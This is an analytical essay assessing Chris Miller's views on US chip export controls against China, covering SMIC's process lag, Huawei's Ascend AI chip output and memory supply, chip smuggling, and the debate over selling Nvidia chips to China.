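Patel and colleagues subtitled their September 2023 analysis "US Sanctions Have Failed". They judged the Kirin 9000S to be about level with Qualcomm chips that were one to two years old, and pointed out that China could still import the model of DUV machine that TSMC had used to mass-produce 7-nanometre chips. But they wanted wider controls, with limits on all immersion machines, on servicing and on the chemicals and other tools that fabs use, which they believed could stop China's chip industry "in its tracks". They thus disagree with Miller over his reluctance to expand the controls.

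They also predicted that, if the restrictions stayed as they were, Huawei and SMIC would have a true 5-nanometre chip in 2025 or 2026. Their threshold was 130 million transistors per square millimetre, which N+3 does not reach. However, the US and its allies tightened the restrictions several times from September 2023. It is hard to know how much of the shortfall is due to the new rules and how much to the difficulty of the work.

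CSIS drew the more limited conclusion from the phone that China had narrowed the gap with the leaders, but that this did not make the controls useless. The October 2022 controls were meant to push China's chipmakers back to technology older than 14 nanometres, and SMIC had moved forward instead. But the memory maker YMTC had to abandon its most advanced product, at least temporarily.

That seems a better reading than outright failure, although SMIC's lag behind TSMC, measured in years, has since grown. The Mate 60 Pro came five years after TSMC began 7-nanometre production, but by late 2026 SMIC had still not matched the 5-nanometre process that TSMC introduced in 2020. Miller's forecast of delay at the cutting edge has therefore been fairly accurate.

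The other half of his "sweet spot" has done worse. Huawei had used Qualcomm processors in its flagship phones after TSMC stopped making Huawei's own chips, but with SMIC's help it no longer needed them. Patel and colleagues estimated that if Huawei fully recovered, Qualcomm and the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek could lose as much as $7.6 billion in revenue.

### Did the controls cause China's drive for self-reliance?

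Many critics go further and say the controls backfired. Noahpinion put to Miller their argument that China would have depended on American chips for longer without the controls, but would now learn to make everything itself.

The argument is most persuasive for Huawei and TSMC. Until late 2020 Huawei was one of TSMC's largest customers. It was the only customer for TSMC's first EUV process and, with Apple, among the first for its 5-nanometre process. Because Huawei competed with Apple, it had every reason to stay with the best foundry. Had it stayed, SMIC would have lacked a large customer willing to help it through the early, low-yield stage of a new process, as Apple does for TSMC. The US gave SMIC that customer by cutting Huawei off from TSMC.

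In *Backfire*, Balbontin (2025) makes a broader case. Huawei says it had replaced more than 13,000 components by 2023, and Balbontin estimates that American firms missed out on at least $33 billion in sales to Huawei between 2021 and 2024. Huawei's share of the world market for telecoms equipment also rose by about two percentage points after 2018. But phones need far more advanced chips than telecoms equipment does, and the damage to Huawei's phone business was severe.

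Miller replied that the critics had the chronology backwards, because Chinese leaders had been calling for less dependence on the US since at least 2014 and were already spending billions of dollars a year on it. Critics could still argue that the controls would make Chinese policy more effective, but he had not seen anyone explain why. He thought funding did not seem to have risen, and Beijing already knew how dependent it was. He allowed that the controls might have usefully changed relations between Chinese firms and the government, but he had not seen anyone explain how. He expected the loss of tools and foreign expertise to make catching up harder.

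Miller is right about the origin of the policy. Even Balbontin writes that Huawei foresaw American action as early as 2012 and invested heavily to prepare for it. But before 2018, although the Chinese government had wanted self-reliance for years, Chinese companies largely went on buying the best foreign products. CSIS says that American action against ZTE and Huawei then turned self-sufficiency from a goal of industrial policy into a national security priority. By 2021, YMTC had more than 800 people working full-time to remove American suppliers, in a campaign that began about two years earlier, around the time the US put Huawei on the Entity List. Miller was answering a question about the October 2022 controls, so his reply does not address the effect of these earlier American actions.

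It also doesn't deal with companies' incentives, which offer the kind of explanation he said was missing. A Chinese fab that fears losing its foreign suppliers has a reason to test worse domestic tools and help their makers improve them. Some fabs now do this even with lithography machines. Companies' relations with the government changed too. In March 2023 Beijing reportedly put Huawei, SMIC and two toolmakers at the centre of a new self-reliance programme and gave Huawei unusual influence over policy. More recently, according to Ahmad and Wagner, the government has had SMIC license its N+2 and N+3 processes to its rival Hua Hong, so controls aimed at SMIC alone would now achieve less.

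None of this shows that China is further ahead than it would have been without controls. ASML had been ready to ship EUV machines to China, and SMIC planned to develop an EUV process with European research laboratories. Without controls, SMIC might have had less business from Huawei but much better equipment. Huawei was selling phones with 5-nanometre TSMC chips in 2020, and six years later SMIC still cannot make chips that dense for it. The controls seem to have given Chinese firms a stronger motive to build their own supply chain but also made it considerably harder to do so, and so far the second effect looks larger for the most advanced chips.

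The new incentives could outlast the controls, because a company that has lost a supplier once may not want to rely on it again. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), a report in China's state-run Global Times, cites industry observers who call the shift to domestic chips irreversible regardless of US policy. SMIC had record revenue in the third quarter of 2026, with 90.8 per cent of its sales in China. But it attributed the better-than-expected result to power, speciality memory and controller chips, which mostly use older processes, so the figures are weak evidence of demand for its most advanced chips.

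## Huawei's AI chips and Miller's assessment from 2024 to 2026

AI chips are harder for China's industry to make than phone processors because they are larger and most need HBM, which Chinese firms had barely begun to make by 2025. Huawei still shipped hundreds of thousands of AI chips in 2024 and 2025, mainly because it had obtained the most difficult parts from Taiwan and South Korea. Miller has argued throughout this period that China remains far behind in computing power, and enough figures are now available to check much of his case.

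### Where the parts came from

Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, combines two processor dies (single pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) with eight stacks of HBM. TSMC could not legally make dies for Huawei after 2020, but Huawei got them through a shell company that bought them from TSMC until 2024. Miller puts the total at over 2 million dies. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, put it at more than 2.9 million, enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs.

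Much of the memory reached China legally. The US announced its limits on HBM on 2 December 2024 but gave companies until the end of the month to comply. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in those weeks. They estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks in all, enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs.

SMIC's contribution is less certain. Patel and colleagues expected it to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million older 910Bs. But IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) notes that every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip had found TSMC dies and Korean memory. As of October 2025, there was no direct evidence that SMIC had made Ascend dies in volume.

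The scale of the TSMC purchases surprised Miller. In his July 2025 interview with TBPN Digest, he said people had expected evasion to involve thousands of chips at most, not millions. He thought broad rules without serious enforcement were worse than no rules.

### Miller's assessment in July 2025

In the same interview, Miller estimated that SMIC was five to six years behind TSMC in mass-producing good-quality processors, and that Chinese toolmakers were about ten years behind ASML, Applied Materials and Tokyo Electron. His estimate for SMIC still fits the company's position in late 2026.

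He gave his reasons that month in *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He wrote that the controls on chipmaking tools had worked and had left China "a marginal producer of AI chips". He cited testimony by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025. By comparison, China had legally imported about 1 million Nvidia chips in 2024. Miller expected Chinese capacity to grow but thought China was unlikely to catch up.

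Lutnick's figure was probably much too low. Patel and colleagues called it "significantly off the mark" and estimated that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascends in 2025. The research group Epoch AI later estimated 800,000. That is close to the number of Nvidia chips in Miller's comparison, but most of Huawei's chips seem to have depended on foreign dies, foreign memory or both. The higher figure therefore does little to weaken Miller's claim about what China could make by itself.

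Miller also judged the controls by China's share of AI data centres abroad. He found only one announced deal, for 3,000 Ascends in Malaysia, which the Malaysian government later retracted. By September 2026 Huawei was looking at markets such as Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). But it had few chips to spare for them. Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) reports that the company admitted it could not keep up with demand.

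### Have the controls slowed Chinese AI models?

In July 2025 Miller thought American export controls had not really put Chinese AI models behind American ones, since benchmarks showed no significant gap. He said larger American data centres might open one within a year or two, but the trend of the previous three years suggested otherwise. He thought the controls might do more to limit how widely Chinese firms could offer their models. The Chinese lab DeepSeek had to restrict access to its service after releasing its R1 model in early 2025, presumably because it lacked chips. Yet media reports suggested that up to 80 per cent of China's AI chips were idle, which Miller blamed partly on badly run state companies. He wondered whether the controls had led such companies to buy chips for political reasons, though he called the evidence weak.

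By January 2026 he had changed his mind about the models. In *What We've Learned from the DeepSeek AI Shock, a Year Later*, on Tufts University's website, he wrote that American firms led in chips, model quality and sales. He cited DeepSeek's own researchers, who had written in December that closed models were improving faster than open ones and attributed part of the difference to having less computing power for training. They were comparing open and closed models, not Chinese and American ones, but they were well placed to know what was limiting DeepSeek.

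The revised view fits late 2026 better. In November the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the top three, and the best Chinese models were some months behind. That lag is still far smaller than the one in chipmaking, so Miller's original point that the controls had hurt China's chip industry much more than its models still holds.

### Would SMIC have come second to TSMC?

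Miller's strongest claim for the tool controls is that, without them, SMIC would probably have made far more advanced AI chips than Samsung, Intel or anyone else except TSMC. SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 and probably bought many more. The Chinese government would have put in more money, and foreign rivals, expecting low profits, would have invested less, as has happened with older kinds of chip.

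Given TSMC's dominance, second place would not be very hard to reach. An estimate by Patel and colleagues gives a rough idea of what SMIC might have managed. They estimated that if China had enough HBM for all the advanced dies it could make, it could produce over 5 million 910Cs in 2026, even without EUV. IFP counts five 910Cs as one Nvidia B300, so this would be about 1 million B300-equivalents, or 15 per cent of the 6.89 million that IFP projected for American firms. EUV would presumably have raised the total.

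But as GlobalFoundries found, EUV machines are little use without enough sales to pay for them. If the US had blocked neither the EUV sale nor Huawei's orders, Huawei would probably have stayed with TSMC, and Chinese AI companies would have kept buying from Nvidia. Miller's scenario is most convincing if SMIC gets EUV while Huawei remains cut off. With no controls, SMIC would have struggled to find customers, and its reaching second place seems possible rather than likely.

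### The 5 per cent estimate

In *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Miller, 2025), his written testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 2 December 2025, Miller said that China's capacity to make chips below 7 nanometres would be less than 5 per cent of the West's in 2026 and 2027. Since China has around 20 per cent of the world's GDP, he called this "a major roadblock". He added that most or all of the high-bandwidth memory in Huawei's latest chips still came from Korea, and most or all of the processors from Taiwan.

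The 5 per cent comes from the IFP report, which is based on estimates from officials, consultancies and the press. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants tighter controls, but it cites its sources. It estimated that the US and its partners had 35 to 38 times China's capacity in 2025 after adjusting for quality, which puts China's at a little under 3 per cent of theirs. These figures include 7-nanometre production, so Miller's "sub-7nm" is slightly wrong. They also leave out yields. IFP cites reports that only 5 to 20 per cent of Ascend chips work, against a likely 60 to 80 per cent of Nvidia's. With yields included, the gap is more than 170 times.

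Miller then overstated the gap by describing China as having access to only 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power. China has access to more computing power than it produces in a year, because it also uses Nvidia chips that it imported legally or smuggled in, and Chinese companies train models in data centres abroad. IFP itself put the American lead in AI supercomputing capacity at about five to one, much smaller than the lead in production.

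As a forecast of production, though, the 5 per cent figure has been fairly accurate. The table below shows Epoch AI's estimates for the two companies. The last row gives the number of Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022, that would match each company's output in theoretical processing power.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
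| H100-equivalents, 2026 | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei's computing output in 2026 is thus just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and Epoch AI puts the upper limit at 6 per cent. If other Chinese designers together make half as much as Huawei, as the brokerage Bernstein estimated for 2025, the Chinese total is nearly 6 per cent of Nvidia's. The percentage is lower when compared with all Western output, which includes AI chips from Google, Amazon and AMD.

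### How Huawei doubled its output

The number of chips in 2026 is still higher than many analysts expected. Patel and colleagues predicted in September 2025 that Huawei's production would fall once its foreign HBM ran out, because Chinese memory makers could supply only enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* gave a higher forecast, with enough memory for about 600,000 chips as powerful as the H100.

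Huawei got around part of the shortage by making a chip, the Ascend 950PR, that does not need HBM. An AI model answers a question in two stages. In prefill, the chip processes the whole question at once, which takes a lot of calculation but relatively little reading from memory. In decode, the chip produces the answer piece by piece, and for each piece it has to reread the model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. A chip that reads 1.6 terabytes a second can go through 100 gigabytes of weights 16 times a second, while one that reads 4 terabytes a second can do so 40 times. The 950PR has the slower memory and is meant for prefill, while the 950DT has HBM and is better at decode.

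Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 750,000 of its 950PR chips, 320,000 of the 950DT, and 430,000 of the 910C, the last using its remaining foreign memory. It expects three-quarters of the 950DTs to have Chinese HBM. If the 950PR's memory is also Chinese, as Epoch AI thinks likely, about two-thirds of the year's chips will have domestic memory. SMIC probably also makes most of their processors. Miller's description of Huawei as dependent on foreign silicon was fair for 2025 but is becoming outdated.

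Huawei also made the dies smaller, probably to improve yields. Each die in the 910C covers about 6.65 square centimetres, compared with 4 in the 950. At the defect rate reported for SMIC's N+2 process, the simple yield model gives a yield of 39 per cent for the larger die and 57 per cent for the smaller one. But the smaller dies make the chip weaker, and the 950DT does about half as many calculations per second as an H100.

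Epoch AI does not expect Huawei to close the gap by 2030. It projects that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as China can make for Huawei, falling to 11 times in 2028, but that Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly 3 times to 9 over the same period. Multiplying the two gaps for 2028 implies that Huawei would produce about 1 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia if it used only Chinese HBM. If it also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as China made for it, it would reach about 11 per cent.

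### Smuggling and Miller's other risks

Miller named four things that could erode the American lead: better software could make computing power less important, Chinese firms could make better chips than expected, smuggling could grow, or other countries could adopt Chinese chips. He did not think any of them was happening on a large scale. On Chinese chipmaking, he noted that investors valued TSMC at over $1 trillion and SMIC at less than $100 billion, though a company's value reflects expected profits as much as technology.

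Miller's view of chip smuggling is the most open to question. He saw "no evidence" that smuggling was large enough to affect the strategic balance, partly because thousands of smuggled chips are hard to connect and run together. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, is about 3 per cent of the world's stock, which supports Miller. But it is three-quarters of what Huawei will produce in 2026, and at the top of the range smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI computing power.

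In IFP's scenarios for 2026, US companies would gain 31 times as much new computing power as Chinese ones if no American chips reached China, but only about 12 times as much if smugglers diverted 4 per cent of American production. Miller's claim also implicitly excludes the largest known case, the TSMC dies that went into most of the Ascends Huawei made before 2026.

Prosecutors have since brought bigger cases. Fortune (2026) reports that in March they charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. He has pleaded not guilty.

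### Selling Nvidia chips to China

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, with the US government taking 25 per cent of the revenue. IFP calculates that the H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20, and says Huawei does not plan to match the H200 before the end of 2027.

David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued that sales would keep Chinese customers "addicted" to American chips and so hold back Huawei. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that American technological leadership depended on Nvidia's market share. Others have argued that China is less likely to attack Taiwan while it depends on chips from TSMC. Miller answered this last argument in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, saying that most of the advanced chips China gets from Taiwan are for phones and computers, so AI chips make little difference.

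Miller told the Senate that large-scale sales would undermine America's "commanding lead" in computing power. In a newspaper article that month, *Trump wants to sell Nvidia chips to China* (Miller, 2025), he added that chip sales help Nvidia but also help Chinese cloud companies compete with American ones, whose profit margins often exceed the government's 25 per cent fee. He said this was why Microsoft and Amazon, unusually, had backed a bill to restrict the sales. The argument explains the companies' positions well, but it does not show that the US as a whole would lose money.

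The "addiction" argument for selling American chips to China depends on those chips taking sales from Huawei. As long as Huawei can sell every chip it has the memory to make, American chips mostly add to China's total supply. Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND, who appeared with Miller on ChinaTalk, also doubted that dependence would last. He said that Google and others had moved away from Nvidia's software at a one-time cost, and that Volkswagen's years of success in China had not stopped the Chinese carmaker BYD. The argument for sales could strengthen later in the decade if Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) becomes plentiful and Huawei has to compete for customers.

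Another argument for selling chips to China is that AI may not become decisive soon. An article from Brookings argues that looser controls may be right if superintelligence is not imminent. As Heim explained the argument, whose conclusion he did not accept, chips improve so fast that today's will hardly matter in five or six years, so the US could sell now and stop later. Miller partly shares the doubts about timing. He told the Senate he was sceptical of an "AGI threshold", a sudden leap in what AI can do, and expected AI's effects to spread through the economy over many years. But he thinks a lead in computing power matters even if the effects are gradual, because the country whose companies build the world's data centres will gain customers and political influence.

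### Pressure to buy Chinese chips

Miller better anticipated Beijing's side of the chip trade. In his 2023 interview with Noahpinion, he wondered whether China's leaders might start pressing companies to buy domestic chips "even if they're worse". He said that electronics was the only major industry without strong pressure to buy Chinese, and that the policy had been tolerable in most others because Chinese products were already close to the best.

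Soon after the US allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China's security ministry warned of spying through foreign chips, and its internet regulator summoned Nvidia over a supposed remote "kill switch". Miller saw three possible motives: genuine fear, a wish to help Huawei, and an attempt to make Nvidia lobby Washington for more concessions. By October, Chinese regulators had banned purchases of the H20 and another weakened Nvidia chip. When Trump approved H200 sales to China, FDD (2025) reported that Beijing would limit purchases and exclude the chips from subsidies.

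Beijing has not kept foreign chips out entirely. IFP had predicted that the bans would be brief or partial because Huawei could not meet demand. In March 2026, as IFP later reported, Huang said Nvidia would restart H200 production for China after Chinese regulators gave approval. Heim had suggested that a sensible Chinese government would make sure Huawei sold everything it could produce and let Nvidia supply the rest, which seems close to what happened. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that Huawei and its Chinese rival Cambricon are set to dominate China's AI server market.

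### Do China's leaders doubt the importance of AI?

Miller has also suggested that China's shortage of AI chips is partly a choice. On ChinaTalk in August 2025, he said Xi Jinping did not seem very "AI-pilled", meaning convinced that AI will decide the future. His best evidence was that SMIC still used much of its 7-nanometre capacity to make phone processors, which made little sense if China believed it was in a race to build AGI.

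SMIC's choice has a simpler explanation. Patel and colleagues point out that small phone processors are better business when yields are poor, and that extra Ascend dies are of little use without memory. China also asked the US to relax its limits on HBM during the 2025 trade talks, which suggests that officials knew a lack of memory was holding Huawei back and cared about it. Still, Patel and colleagues partly agree with Miller, because they saw no strategic reason for Huawei to make so many phone chips when other Chinese phone companies could still buy theirs from TSMC.

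Comparisons of spending are hard to interpret for another reason. Hass (2026) argues in *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* that the two countries have different goals, and that private investment drives American AI while state planning drives China's. The roughly $340 billion that Miller says the largest American cloud companies invested in 2025 reflects their managers' beliefs rather than the US government's. Chinese companies could not have spent as much on advanced chips, because export controls stopped them from buying the best ones. And a government that expects AI to spread gradually through the economy, as Miller does, could take it very seriously without switching every production line from phone chips to AI chips.
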